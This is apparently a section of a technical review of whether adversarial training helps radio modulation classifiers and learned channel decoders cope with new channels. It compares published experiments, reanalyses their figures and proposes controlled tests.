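Networks trained on AWGN tend to do worst on a new channel. In Perenda and colleagues' tests, an AWGN-trained ResNet lost up to 27.7 percentage points of accuracy when moved to another channel, and a plain convolutional network lost up to 32.3. On Wang and colleagues' most severe Rayleigh channel, at SNRs of 0 dB and above, a network trained on AWGN reached 48.8% accuracy and one trained on mild Rician fading reached 70.3%. This is a problem for the argument in SafeAMC, because Maroto and colleagues inspected the features of networks trained only on AWGN.

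Part of a drop in accuracy may come from fading itself, which makes the task harder for every classifier, rather than from poor transfer. Safak and colleagues report figures that separate the two effects. Their AWGN-trained network lost 7.4 points on Rayleigh fading, but a network trained on Rayleigh fading scored only 84.6% there. So about 2.8 points of the drop reflect the harder channel, and the other 4.6 reflect the mismatch between training and test channels.

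A channel mismatch can also lower accuracy when the new channel is easier. AWGN should be no harder than Rayleigh fading at the same SNR, yet the Rayleigh-trained ResNeXt in the table lost 27.3 points on it, even with a module that could rotate and rescale its input before classification. When Perenda and colleagues retrained only the last layer, using a tenth of the labelled data, accuracy on AWGN rose by about 20 points. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the features failed. Here, most of the useful features must have survived the change of channel, and the final layer was combining them in a way that suited Rayleigh fading.

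The loss in Safak and colleagues' test is probably small because the network's input is a spectrogram. Their Rayleigh channel multiplies the whole signal by one random complex number, which rotates the constellation and changes the gain. The spectrogram records only power, so the rotation leaves it unchanged. The change of gain does affect it, and also lowers the SNR. By this report's calculation, about 10% of the signals fade by more than 10 dB. Without phase, the network confuses QPSK with 8PSK, which Safak and colleagues hope to fix with inputs that preserve phase.

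Fading does more damage when echoes spread over several symbols. In Perenda and colleagues' standard Rayleigh channel, echoes arrive up to 8.5 microseconds late, about a fifth of a symbol, so the channel mostly scales and rotates the constellation. At higher sampling rates, symbols are shorter, so the same echoes overlap the symbols that follow. Networks trained at one sampling rate and tested at others lost up to 68 points in fading, but the change did no harm in AWGN.

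On the recordings, the network trained on simulated signals scored 40 points below one trained on recorded signals, even though the two radios had a clear line of sight and the simulation already included Rician fading. Ali and colleagues did not simulate the hardware's synchronisation errors, which may explain much of the gap.

Their simulations also show that a change in noise level alone can sharply reduce accuracy. A network trained only at 22 dB SNR scored 50.5% at 14 dB and 25.4% at 10 dB, the latter no better than guessing among four classes. Networks trained at those noise levels scored 98.0% and 93.7%. Few designers would train at a single SNR, but insensitivity to noise should help with this kind of channel shift.

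### Do constellation features survive the move?

Maroto and colleagues attribute the fragility of ordinary networks to spurious correlations in the training data. Perenda and colleagues instead conclude that their plain convolutional network learns the shape of the constellation, and that it fails on new channels because fading changes this shape. They base this on Grad-CAM heat maps, in which the highest weights fell on constellation points and the transitions between them. However, they show maps only for BPSK and QPSK, and a heat map is weak evidence about what a network computes.

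*Accumulated Polar Feature-based Deep Learning for Efficient and Lightweight Automatic Modulation Classification* reports that the likelihood classifier set the upper bound on performance on AWGN but degraded more under fading than the learned classifiers, because its channel model was wrong. The hybrid likelihood ratio test also degraded severely. Its search grid for gain and phase was a compromise between accuracy and computation, so a finer search might have done better.

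Wang and colleagues compared five ways of presenting a signal to a network trained on AWGN and moved to mild Rician fading. They list the accuracy after adapting the network to the new channel and the gain from adaptation. Subtracting one from the other gives the accuracy without adaptation, averaged over SNRs from −20 to 18 dB:

| Input | Accuracy on the new channel, no adaptation |
|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | 37.7% |
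| Raw samples | 35.6% |
| Spectrum | 31.5% |
| Amplitude and phase | 28.6% |
| Density map of the constellation plane | 23.1% |

Autocorrelation measures how each sample relates to earlier ones. It multiplies one sample by the complex conjugate of another, which cancels any constant phase rotation, and dividing by the signal's power removes the gain. This makes it stable across many channels, but it contains little information about the constellation. If symbols are independent and average to zero, BPSK, QPSK and 16QAM signals with the same pulse shape and power have the same expected autocorrelation, so the values measured from finite signals differ only by chance. A feature can thus hold up on new channels because it leaves out much of what the optimal detector uses.

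The density map came last, although it is the input closest to what the likelihood classifier uses. Wang and colleagues argue that constellation geometry is sensitive to the channel. That is true in theory, but in their measurements the density map changed less between the two channels than the raw samples did and separated the classes much less well, which suggests another cause. They built the map from raw samples, including those between symbols, so the constellation was blurred even before the channel changed. The map's last place would count against the transfer claim only if the map had done well on AWGN, and they do not report its accuracy there.

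### Adversarially trained networks on a new dataset

A limited search found no experiment since 2021 that compares adversarially and ordinarily trained modulation classifiers on unattacked signals from a new channel. Neither SafeAMC nor *Learning the unknown* combines adversarial training with a change of channel.

The closest experiment is in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* by Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues. They trained networks on RML2016.10a and tested them on RML2018.01a, using the seven modulations the datasets share. The test signals are longer (1,024 samples instead of 128), and the simulated channel is more difficult. They mainly study how to adapt networks to the new dataset, but they also report results without adaptation.

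To generate the perturbations, Owfi and colleagues trained eleven substitute networks on each dataset and ran five attack methods against each network, which gave 55 combinations. They used 50 for training and kept five for the test. Besides ordinary and adversarial training, they tried meta-learning, in which every training round imitates the arrival of a new attack. The network takes a few learning steps on signals perturbed in one way, and the training algorithm then adjusts the starting weights so that those steps work better.

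They report error rates, which convert to these accuracies:

| Training on RML2016.10a | Accuracy on attacked RML2018.01a signals, no adaptation |
|---|---|
| None | 14.3% |
| Ordinary | 20.4% |
| Adversarial | 34.0% |
| Adversarial with meta-learning | 46.4% |

The first row is the accuracy of guessing among seven classes. Adversarial training raised accuracy by 13.6 points over ordinary training, and meta-learning added another 12.4. Every test signal carried an attack, so these gains don't by themselves support the transfer claim. A complete comparison needs accuracy with and without an attack, on both the old dataset and the new one. Owfi and colleagues report accuracy only for attacked signals from the new dataset.

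Without the networks' accuracies on unattacked signals from the new dataset, the table can't show whether adversarial training improved transfer, worsened it or left it unchanged. Suppose both networks scored 50% on those signals. The attack would then have lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 30 points and the adversarially trained network's by 16, so adversarial training would have improved robustness but not transfer. If the ordinary network had scored 60% and the adversarially trained one 40%, adversarial training would have made transfer worse. If they had scored 25% and 40%, it would have made transfer better.

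The training also differs from that in SafeAMC, where Maroto and colleagues compute each perturbation against the network they are training. Owfi and colleagues take theirs from substitute networks, which is closer to adding varied interference to the training data. Their meta-learning uses many combinations of attack and substitute, and the gain from it suggests that variety may matter. They did not include a network trained with random noise of the same power, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the perturbations being adversarial.

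Fine-tuning on some labelled signals from the new dataset improved accuracy about as much as adversarial training did. Ordinary fine-tuning on ten signals per class raised the ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 20.4% to 36.2%, slightly above that of the adversarially trained network without adaptation.

### Noise added after an attack

SafeAMC itself contains one test in which the signal changes after the attack. Maroto and colleagues wanted to model an attacker who transmits from a distance, so that the receiver's noise comes on top of the perturbation. They added Gaussian noise at 20 dB SNR to the attacked signals of RML2018.01a. The ResNet's results were:

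| Training | Attack in the test | Without added noise | With added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25 dB SPR | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| Ordinary | 20 dB SPR | 17.7% | 25.1% |
| Ordinary | 15 dB SPR | 10.6% | 15.4% |
| Adversarial, 20 dB | 25 dB SPR | 34.2% | 34.0% |
| Adversarial, 20 dB | 20 dB SPR | 32.5% | 32.8% |
| Adversarial, 20 dB | 15 dB SPR | 28.6% | 29.3% |

The noise helped the ordinary network because the attacker had fitted the perturbation closely to that network, and random changes of similar power made the fit worse. The adversarially trained network's accuracy hardly changed. Maroto and colleagues say this is because the network relies on features that are less susceptible to perturbations and, by extension, to a small amount of noise.

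That explanation is plausible, but the figures would look much the same if it were wrong. The 20 dB attack lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 3.6 points, from 36.1% to 32.5%, so disrupting the attack could restore at most 3.6 points. The ordinary network lost 43.1 points. The noise restored 7.4 points in the ordinary network and 0.3 in the adversarially trained one, which is 17% and 8% of what each had lost. The gap between the networks is therefore much smaller as a share of the attack's damage than in points.

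The added noise did not create a new channel either. The training signals already had SNRs from −20 to 30 dB. Adding noise at an SNR of 20 dB lowers a 30 dB signal to about 19.6 dB and a 10 dB signal to about 9.6 dB, and it changes noisier signals even less. Every test signal therefore stayed within the range of noise levels seen in training, and the noise was of the same kind. The result shows at most that the adversarially trained network is insensitive to a little extra noise. It would be evidence about transfer if the training signals had all had high SNRs, as in Ali and colleagues' experiment.

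Most channel changes are also far larger than the perturbations used in adversarial training. The comparison here is this report's own and uses average power. Rotating a signal by an angle $\varphi$ moves each point by $2\sin(\varphi/2)$ times its distance from the centre. A perturbation at 20 dB SPR has a tenth of the signal's amplitude, so it can reproduce a rotation of at most 5.7 degrees. At 15 dB the limit is 10.2 degrees. In Rayleigh fading every rotation is equally likely, so only 3% lie within 5.7 degrees of zero.

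Other distortions exceed the limit just as easily. An echo stays within it only if it is at least 20 dB weaker than the main path, but the echoes in Perenda and colleagues' Rayleigh channel are 1 and 5 dB weaker. Wang and colleagues use a frequency offset of 50 Hz at 25,000 symbols per second, which rotates the constellation by 0.72 degrees per symbol. The rotation passes the limit of 5.7 degrees after eight symbols and reaches 92 degrees after 128. Adversarial training may still help with these distortions, but only if the network generalises well beyond the perturbations it was trained to resist.

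### Why a smaller drop can mislead

Even if the missing test showed that the adversarially trained network lost fewer points of accuracy on the new channel, that alone would not establish the transfer claim, because a classifier that starts with lower accuracy has less to lose.

Perenda and colleagues' classifier based on high-order cumulants lost at most 8.2 points of accuracy when moved from AWGN to another channel, compared with 27.7 for the ResNet, and they describe it as much less sensitive to the channel model. But it was also far less accurate. It scored 44.6% on their standard Rayleigh channel and 38.6% on the one with other echoes, a drop of 6.0 points. The ResNet lost 5.7 points there and still scored 73.5%. Guessing among the 20 classes would score 5%. The cumulant classifier lost 15% of its accuracy above that level, and the ResNet lost 8%.

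Adversarial training also makes accuracy drops hard to compare, because it lowers the accuracy a network starts from. At 20 dB, it lowered the ResNet's clean accuracy on RML2018.01a from 60.8% to 36.1%, where guessing scores 4.2%. If both networks kept 70% of their accuracy above guessing on a new channel, the ordinary one would fall by 17.0 points to 43.8% and the adversarially trained one by 9.6 points to 26.5%. Judged only by the drops, adversarial training would look better by more than seven points, although both networks kept the same share of their accuracy above guessing and the ordinary one was still far more accurate.

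Accuracy averaged over all modulations can hide a related effect. A channel that blurs the distinction between 16QAM and 64QAM would lower an ordinary network's accuracy on both. The adversarially trained VT_CNN2_BF already could not tell the two apart, so its accuracy would drop less for that reason.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

The training signals should come from a simulated AWGN channel with a narrow range of SNRs, so that the researchers know exactly which test conditions are new. The first test channels should each change only the phase, frequency offset or noise level, or add a single echo, because adversarial training could easily help with noise and do nothing for rotation. Later tests should use full Rayleigh and Rician fading, and then recorded signals.

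Adversarial training should cover several attack strengths, including some too weak to merge dense constellations. Training with attacks at 30 or 40 dB SPR should reduce clean accuracy less, which makes a fair comparison easier. Reporting results separately for each modulation would show whether any advantage is confined to pairs the network had already stopped separating.

To account for differences in starting accuracy, the researchers could train many ordinary networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, and plot each one's accuracy on the new channel against its accuracy on the training channel. If the transfer claim is right, adversarially trained networks should lie above the resulting curve. To interpret the results, the researchers could also compare the networks' accuracy on the new channel with that of a network trained on that channel and that of the likelihood classifier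 with the true channel parameters, which no classifier can beat on average.

The controls should include networks trained with random noise of the same power as the adversarial perturbations. If these networks do as well as the adversarially trained ones, the attack is unnecessary. But white noise does far less damage than an adversarial perturbation of the same power, so matching power alone is too easy a test, and some controls should use stronger noise.

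The number of training runs would limit how small a difference the experiment could detect. Maroto and colleagues' networks, adversarially trained with ordinary labels, typically had a spread of about three points in clean accuracy. If that is the standard deviation between runs, five runs of each method give a standard error of 1.9 points for the difference, so the experiment could easily miss a true advantage of less than about four points. Twenty runs of each would lower that threshold to about two points.

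Finally, the researchers should measure alignment on the same networks, for instance with the score proposed earlier. If adversarially trained networks do better on new channels without being more aligned, the benefit has some other source. If they are more aligned but do no better, the transfer claim fails even though the alignment claim holds.

If every training signal has the same phase, a network that copies the optimal detector also copies its failure under phase rotation, so greater alignment would predict a larger loss. If the training signals have random phases, the optimal detector has to allow for rotation, and greater alignment should predict a smaller loss. Running both versions would test whether alignment or the variety of the training data carries over to new channels.

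## Training methods aimed at the channel change itself

Several training methods vary the channel directly instead of adding small perturbations to the received signal. Comparing them with adversarial training could help answer a question the transfer claim leaves open, which is whether a network copes with a new channel because it resists small perturbations or because its training included the right kind of variation.

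### Adversarial channels for precoding

The closest published support for the transfer claim comes from a different wireless task. Liu and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial Training*, trained networks for hybrid precoding. A base station with many antennas can aim signals at several users at once by adjusting the strength and phase of what each antenna sends. Hybrid precoding splits this work between digital processing and analogue phase shifters, so the station needs fewer complete transmit chains than antennas. In the simulations, a station with 16 antennas and six transmit chains serves four users. Each network takes the channels between antennas and users as input and outputs the settings for both stages. It is trained to maximise the total data rate while giving every user a required minimum.

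The training uses no labels. It simply minimises a cost $F$, the negative of the total data rate, which causes a problem for adversarial training. The channel with the highest cost may just be a weak one, on which even the best settings give a low rate. Liu and Yang therefore search for the nearby channel on which the network falls furthest short of the best possible settings. For a training channel $h$, a network $f_\theta$ and the unknown optimal policy $f^*$, this channel is

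$$\tilde h=\arg\max_{\|h'-h\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big[F(h',f_\theta(h'))-F(h',f^*(h'))\big]$$

The network then trains to lower its cost on $\tilde h$, with extra terms for the minimum data rates.

Nobody knows $f^*$, but the search needs only the gradient of the optimal cost, which the envelope theorem supplies. At an optimum, small adjustments to the settings do not change the cost to first order, apart from the effect of the constraints. One can therefore compute the gradient as if the settings stayed fixed. Liu and Yang use the trained network's own settings in place of the optimal ones. The algorithm has four steps:

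1. Train the network in the ordinary way for about 50 passes through the data, so that its settings are nearly optimal on the training channels.
2. From then on, after each ordinary update, move every channel in the batch by 5/64 of its norm in the direction that widens the gap fastest, and rescale it to its original norm.
3. Update the network on the moved channels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the moved channels, for five rounds in total.

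Liu and Yang trained three kinds of network on 100,000 Rayleigh channels and tested them without further training on four other families: Rician channels, spatially correlated channels, sparse channels with two to five paths, and standard models of urban mobile networks. They measured data rates as a percentage of those achieved by a slow numerical algorithm, and report gains of roughly 5 to 20% over ordinary training. On Rician channels with a strong direct path, the gain was about 5 points. When the users' channels had a correlation of 0.8, one graph neural network's data rate rose from 79.2% to 93.0%. At a correlation of 0.2, much closer to the training channels, it rose only from 98.7% to 100.0%.

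A convolutional network gained about 10 points even on weakly correlated channels. Liu and Yang attribute this gain to less overfitting, so part of the network's improvement is probably not specific to new channels.

Liu and Yang also tried two existing forms of adversarial training, which gave only marginal gains on Rician channels and did some harm on channels close to Rayleigh. The comparison also changes the strength of the perturbations, so it does not show by itself that ordinary adversarial training fails to help with channel shift. By this report's own calculation, the five rounds of Liu and Yang's method can move a channel by up to 0.39 of its norm. The existing methods had a limit of 8/64, or 0.125, which is smaller if it applies to the whole channel. If it applies to each entry separately, as is common in adversarial training, it allows a change larger than the channel itself.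 Liu and Yang also did not test random channel changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much the search for the worst channel contributes.

Liu and Yang's perturbation produces another possible channel, which changes the correct settings, whereas SafeAMC adds a perturbation to the received signal and keeps the correct answer the same. Changing a classifier's channel gain by $\delta$ would change each received symbol $r_n$ by $\delta s_n$, where $s_n$ is the transmitted point, but an adversarial perturbation of the signal need not have this form. Precoding is also a resource-allocation task with no modulation to recognise, so these results provide no evidence about alignment with the likelihood classifier.

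Liu and Yang cite theory that supports a limited version of the transfer claim. The loss that adversarial training minimises is, asymptotically, an upper bound on the worst expected loss over all data distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the training distribution. This distance measures how far one would have to move the signals, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Adversarial training should therefore protect against any channel change that moves the signals a small enough distance on average.

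### A 30-degree rotation

Many ordinary channel changes move signals much further than that. By the rotation formula in the previous section, turning a QPSK signal by 30 degrees moves every point by about 0.52 times its amplitude. The change has 26.8% of the signal's power, an SPR of 5.7 dB. A QPSK constellation repeats every 90 degrees, so each point is still closest to its original position after the turn, and the distance between the two distributions is just as large as the movement. The bound for a 20 dB attack therefore does not cover this rotation, although the signal is still QPSK.

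Training with a stronger attack would not solve the problem. At an SPR of 8.3 dB, an attacker can already move BPSK and QPSK points to the same midpoints, so a limit on perturbation size wide enough to include the rotation would also include perturbations that make BPSK and QPSK indistinguishable. Rotation is harmless because it moves all the points together, which a size limit alone does not require.

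Copying the optimal detector for an unrotated channel would not help either, as with the rotated BPSK signal in the background section. At 20 dB SNR, that detector would favour 16QAM over QPSK by a factor of about $e^{25}$ per symbol, because the rotated QPSK points lie within 3.5 degrees of four 16QAM points of the same amplitude.

Image researchers found a similar difference between small perturbations and geometric changes. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, showed that image classifiers are also vulnerable to rotations and translations, and called this a fundamentally different setting. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that in one simple task, resistance to small perturbations and resistance to spatial changes are nearly mutually exclusive. In that task, a classifier can resist small perturbations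 by relying on one strong feature, but a spatial change can hide that feature among the others. The proof shows that gaining one kind of robustness can reduce another, but it does not carry over directly to radio, because rotating an image is not the same as rotating a signal's phase.

### Domain-adversarial training

Despite its name, domain-adversarial training involves no perturbed signals. It tries to remove every trace of the channel from a network's features. A feature extractor feeds two classifiers, one that predicts the modulation and one that predicts which channel, or domain, the signal came from. With weights $\theta_f$ for the extractor, $\theta_y$ for the modulation classifier and $\theta_d$ for the domain classifier, the objective is

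$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_y}\max_{\theta_d}\;L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y)-\lambda L_d(\theta_f,\theta_d)$$

Here $L_y$ is the modulation loss on labelled signals from the old channel, $L_d$ is the domain loss on signals from both channels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training adjusts the domain classifier to lower $L_d$ and the extractor to raise it. In practice, a layer between the two reverses the sign of the gradient. The method needs signals from the new channel during training, but not their modulation labels.

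*Deep Domain-Adversarial Adaptation for Automatic Modulation Classification under Channel Variability* (Shahriar, 2025) tested domain-adversarial training on five modulations in simulated Rayleigh and Rician fading. The networks took 202 precomputed features of each signal as input instead of raw samples. The table gives accuracy on the new channel, first for an ordinary network and then for the domain-adversarial one.

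| Sampling frequency | Rayleigh to Rician | Rician to Rayleigh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz | 76.9% → 79.3% | 74.9% → 74.7% |
| 10 MHz | 82.8% → 83.5% | 74.7% → 77.7% |
| 100 MHz | 85.6% → 88.1% | 82.4% → 84.4% |
| 500 MHz | 29.9% → 20.0% | 37.6% → 34.0% |
| 1 GHz | 41.3% → 20.0% | 20.0% → 20.0% |

Up to 100 MHz, the average gain is 1.8 percentage points. At the two highest frequencies, the method never helped, and in three of the four cases the network's accuracy ended at 20%, the same as guessing. Shahriar's largest reported gain, 14.9 points, is for BPSK alone in one direction at 100 MHz. In the other direction at the same frequency, accuracy on 16QAM fell by 10.3 points.

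Even the small gains may not be due to domain-adversarial training. The ordinary network had two hidden layers, while the domain-adversarial one had a larger, three-layer feature extractor. Shahriar also used accuracy on the new channel to decide when to stop training, which requires labels from that channel. The features hardly became less specific to the channel. If they had contained no information about the channel, a domain classifier would have been right about half the time, but its accuracy stayed between 72% and 76% at the lower frequencies and rose slightly in four of the six cases.

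Ali and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same basic ResNet for every method. They adapted networks from simulated signals to unlabelled recordings. At 14 dB SNR, the network scored 55.9% on the recordings without adaptation, 56.6% with domain-adversarial training, and 91.7% with a method called STAR. STAR draws the final classifier's weights at random several times and trains the features so that the resulting predictions agree on the recordings. At 18 dB, domain-adversarial training averaged 48.7%, slightly below the network without adaptation, although its best run reached 76.8%.

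Domain-adversarial training did better when only the noise level changed. A network trained on recordings at 22 dB scored 54.2% on recordings at 14 dB without adaptation and 77.7% with it. Ali and colleagues conclude that the method is useful mainly for shifts within the same kind of data. But noisy signals remained difficult for all five methods they tried. From simulation to recordings at 10 dB, none scored above 46.3%, while a network trained on recordings at that SNR scored 95.7%.

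These failures may occur because the features from two channels can match overall without matching for each modulation. If 16QAM signals on the new channel produce the same features as 64QAM signals on the old one, the domain classifier cannot distinguish the channels, but the modulation classifier labels the 16QAM signals as 64QAM.

### Distorting the training signals

In 2023, Perenda, Rajendran and colleagues, in *Contrastive learning with self-reconstruction for channel-resilient modulation classification*, proposed a method that needs no signals from the new channel. They object that domain adaptation requires retraining for every new channel and a way to detect channel changes. It also assumes that all modulations are equally common in the unlabelled data, and can cause errors when they are not. Suppose half the training signals are BPSK, but only a tenth of those on the new channel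 are. If the features had the same distribution on both channels, an otherwise accurate classifier would label about half the new signals BPSK, so at least about 40% of its answers would be wrong.

The CLSR-AMC method starts from signals on an AWGN channel at a single SNR, 18 dB, and produces four distorted copies of each. It adds noise and rotates the constellation, by up to 30 degrees in the weak version and up to 90 degrees in the strong one. For two of the copies, it also imitates Rician fading by distorting the signal twice, dropping every other sample from both results and joining them end to end.

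One feature encoder then serves three tasks. A classifier predicts the modulation, and a decoder reconstructs the undistorted signal. A contrastive loss pulls together the features of signals with the same modulation and pushes apart those of different modulations, up to a set margin.

Perenda and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same distorted signals, so the effect of the distortions can be separated from that of the extra tasks. The table gives accuracy on 11 modulations, averaged over SNRs from −6 to 20 dB.

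| Training, all with distorted copies | AWGN | Rayleigh | Rician |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLSR-AMC | 81.7% | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| CLSR-AMC, classification loss only | 81.0% | 68.9% | 59.7% |
| Ordinary ResNeXt | 79.1% | 69.9% | 63.0% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 73.5% | 63.5% | 59.1% |

The contrastive and reconstruction losses add at most 1.4 points, and the ordinary ResNeXt is more accurate than CLSR-AMC on both fading channels. The distortions have a much larger effect. Without them, the accuracy of ordinary classifiers trained at 18 dB fell by about 30% on AWGN at other SNRs, 40% on Rayleigh channels and 60% on Rician channels. Adding the distorted copies raised their accuracy on unfamiliar channels by up to about 40%.

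The extra losses help more when labels are scarce. With two labelled signals per modulation and SNR, CLSR-AMC scored 60.9% on Rayleigh channels, compared with 43.6% for the ResNeXt. Perenda and colleagues also conclude that contrastive learning is most useful with few labels.

Later methods mostly changed the distortions used in training. *Enhancing Automatic Modulation Recognition through Robust Global Feature Extraction* (2024) replaces part of a signal with a stretch of another signal of the same modulation, to disrupt patterns that come from the channel or the individual transmitter. This also trains the network to disregard which symbols were sent. *Modulation Consistency-based Contrastive Learning for Self-Supervised Automatic Modulation Classification* (2026) pursues a similar aim by treating different segments of one signal, and copies altered by phase rotation, frequency shifts and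 noise, as matching examples. In *MCLRL* (2025), a reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses the distortions and their strength according to how well the resulting features cluster. *Unsupervised Equivalent Contrastive Learning for Radio Signal Recognition* (2026) criticises earlier contrastive methods for their limited range of distortions.

### Ordinary training on many simulated channels

Since most of CLSR-AMC's benefit came from the distorted signals, a designer could instead train an ordinary classifier on many simulated channels. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) used a classifier trained on signals with frequency offsets of up to 1% of the sampling rate in either direction. A 1% offset rotates the signal by 3.6 degrees per sample, so after two samples the rotation is larger than a 20 dB perturbation could produce. The classifier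 still learned to handle offsets within its training range.

*Digital Operating Mode Classification of Real-World Amateur Radio Transmissions* (2025) had only 180 seconds of audio for each transmission type and found that training on this alone was not practical for recognising real transmissions. It therefore added random changes of volume and frequency, interfering tones and noise to the training data, with new values on every pass. It tested the networks on unaltered recordings. *Approaching Domain Generalization with Embeddings for Robust Discrimination and Recognition* (2025) reports that features learned only from synthetic signals generalised well to real wireless protocols.

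But simulation helps only if it includes the distortions the classifier will meet in use. *CorteXforge* (2026) reports that a convolutional network trained only on RadioML2018 was far less accurate on real recordings of the same modulations. The network gave signals from many classes the same few labels, and noise alone did not explain the drop in accuracy. Perenda and colleagues include timing and frequency offsets in their signal model, but none of their distortions imitates a clock offset, so their results do not show that the network can handle one.

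### What the features learn to ignore

The methods for classification differ in what they train features to ignore and in whether they need signals from the new channel.

| Training method | What the features should ignore | Signals from the new channel |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Any additive change within a size limit | None |
| Domain-adversarial training | Anything that identifies the channel | Unlabelled |
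| CLSR-AMC | Noise, phase rotation and an imitation of Rician fading | None |
| Ordinary training on simulated channels | Whatever the simulation varies | None |

Augmentation looks most suitable for rotation because it can include large rotations without including changes that merge two modulations. However, it requires knowing which distortions to expect. Adversarial training needs no such knowledge, which would be an advantage if its features also handled large channel changes.

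Ignoring a distortion can also discard useful information. *Computationally Efficient Modulation Level Classification Based on Probability Distribution Distance Functions* (2010) compared classical classifiers under phase jitter. Jitter did not affect those that used only the magnitude of each symbol, but those that used the in-phase and quadrature values were highly sensitive to it. Below 10 degrees of jitter, however, the classifiers that used both values performed better because they had twice as many measurements.

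These results suggest that transfer to new channels depends more on varying the right property of the channel during training than on resistance to small perturbations. Ordinary classifiers improved greatly when trained on channel-like distortions without adversarial training, and Liu and Yang got most of their gains from perturbing the channel itself. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (2022) found a similar pattern for images. Perturbing each image separately did not prepare networks for large shifts, and perturbations with a structure shared across a domain worked better. This doesn't refute the transfer claim, since adversarial training could still give a smaller benefit or add to the benefit of augmentation.

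None of these studies fairly compares adversarial training with the other methods for modulation classification. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* comes closest. In its tests, ordinary training followed by domain adaptation reached 43.9% accuracy, and adversarial training alone reached 34.0%. However, every test signal carried an attack, and only the adapted network had labelled signals from the new dataset. Perenda and colleagues' set-up would suit the experiment proposed in the previous section because it already includes ordinary classifiers trained with and without distorted copies of the signals. Adding an adversarially trained ResNeXt, with and without the copies, would show whether adversarial training helps on new channels by itself and whether it adds anything to augmentation.

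## Learned receivers and decoders compared with classical algorithms

Researchers seldom compare modulation networks with the likelihood classifier. Such comparisons are easier for two other receiver tasks, because engineers already use well-understood algorithms for them. One is decoding an error-correcting code, and the other is estimating the channel and detecting the transmitted symbols. In both tasks, networks trained without adversarial examples can match or beat a classical algorithm on the channel they were trained on. Testing these networks under attack and on different channels can show what that success depends on.

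### What a decoder computes

An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message. Every valid bit sequence, or codeword, satisfies a list of parity checks, each requiring a certain group of bits to contain an even number of ones. In low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, each check involves only a few bits. The LDPC(49,24) code turns 24 message bits into 49 transmitted bits. If the transmitter sends the bits as +1 and −1 over an AWGN channel, the optimal decoder picks the codeword closest to the received values. It would have to consider about 17 million codewords for 24 message bits and about $1.8\times10^{19}$ for 64.

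Belief propagation avoids this search by handling one check at a time. It starts with the log-odds $L_j$ that bit $j$ is 0, based only on that bit's received value. For each bit $i$ in a check, it then computes what the other bits in the check imply:

$$m_i=2\,\mathrm{artanh}\prod_{j\neq i}\tanh\!\left(\frac{L_j}{2}\right)$$

The decoder adds these values to the bit's own log-odds and repeats the process. If a check contains three bits and two of them have log-odds of 4 and −1, the formula gives −0.96 for the third. The third bit is probably a 1, but the evidence is no stronger than the weaker input. The sum-product decoder uses this formula. The min-sum decoder needs less computation because it keeps only the overall sign and the smallest magnitude, which here gives −1.

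Belief propagation gives exact probabilities if the graph that links bits to checks has no loops. In a graph with loops, evidence from a bit can return to it and be counted again as if it were new. This makes the probabilities approximate, and the repeated updates may never converge. The graphs of the codes in the following experiments have loops, so a network that beats belief propagation may still perform worse than the optimal decoder.

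### Attacks on transformer decoders

Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, attacked two transformer decoders, ECCT and CrossMPT. They trained the decoders on simulated AWGN signals and tested them on LDPC codes and polar codes, another family used in 5G. The signal-to-noise ratio, measured per message bit, was 4 to 6 dB. They report the inverse frame error rate, the average number of codewords per decoding failure.

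For CrossMPT on LDPC(49,24) at 6 dB, this figure fell from 50,000 to 26 under a 20-step PGD attack, but only to 9,800 under random noise of supposedly equal size. A universal perturbation, one fixed vector added to every received signal, lowered it to 640. The damage was much smaller in heavier noise, with the PGD attack lowering the figure from 89 to 10 at 4 dB.

Lei and colleagues also computed perturbations against ECCT and applied them to other decoders, including DDECC, a learned decoder based on diffusion. The table gives the inverse frame error rate on LDPC(121,60) at 6 dB.

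| Decoder | No perturbation | Random | Universal, made for ECCT | PGD, made for ECCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT | 11,000 | 3,600 | 800 | 17 |
| CrossMPT | 17,000 | 3,800 | 880 | 55 |
| DDECC | 14,000 | 3,200 | 950 | 73 |
| Min-sum | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| Sum-product | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |

Without perturbations, the learned decoders clearly beat min-sum here but not sum-product. CrossMPT's lead over sum-product is about eight errors in a million codewords, which could be chance. The learned decoders' advantage is clearer on the Polar(128,64) code, where CrossMPT scored 10,000 and sum-product 680. The PGD perturbations made for ECCT reversed that order, with CrossMPT at 49 and sum-product at 560.

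Like the constellation plots in SafeAMC, these results bear on alignment. If ECCT had learned the optimal decoder's boundaries, the most efficient perturbation would push the signal towards another codeword, and that should harm any good decoder. Perturbations that harm learned decoders but hardly affect sum-product must mostly push in some other direction. Lei and colleagues therefore suggest that learned decoders may get their gains from brittle features specific to the training distribution. But this argument holds only if all the decoders faced perturbations of the same size, and the published figures cast doubt on that.

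### How large were the perturbations?

The formula in the paper limits the perturbation's length to 0.001 times that of the received vector, so the perturbation has at most a millionth of the vector's energy. But the paper's text describes the limit as a thousandth of the signal energy. The two limits correspond to SPRs of roughly 60 dB and 30 dB, respectively. The following check is this report's own.

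A random perturbation acts like extra channel noise, so the harm it should do can be estimated from each decoder's unperturbed results at 5 and 6 dB. A perturbation with a thousandth of the energy adds about 0.02 dB of noise. That should lower sum-product from 15,000 to about 14,000 on LDPC(121,60), which is what Lei and colleagues report. A perturbation with a millionth of the energy would have no visible effect. The other classical decoders also show small losses, so their results fit the limit on energy, not length.

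The learned decoders' results fit neither. On LDPC(49,24) at 6 dB, lowering CrossMPT from 50,000 to 9,800 would take nearly 0.5 dB of extra noise or a perturbation with about 2.3% of the received energy.

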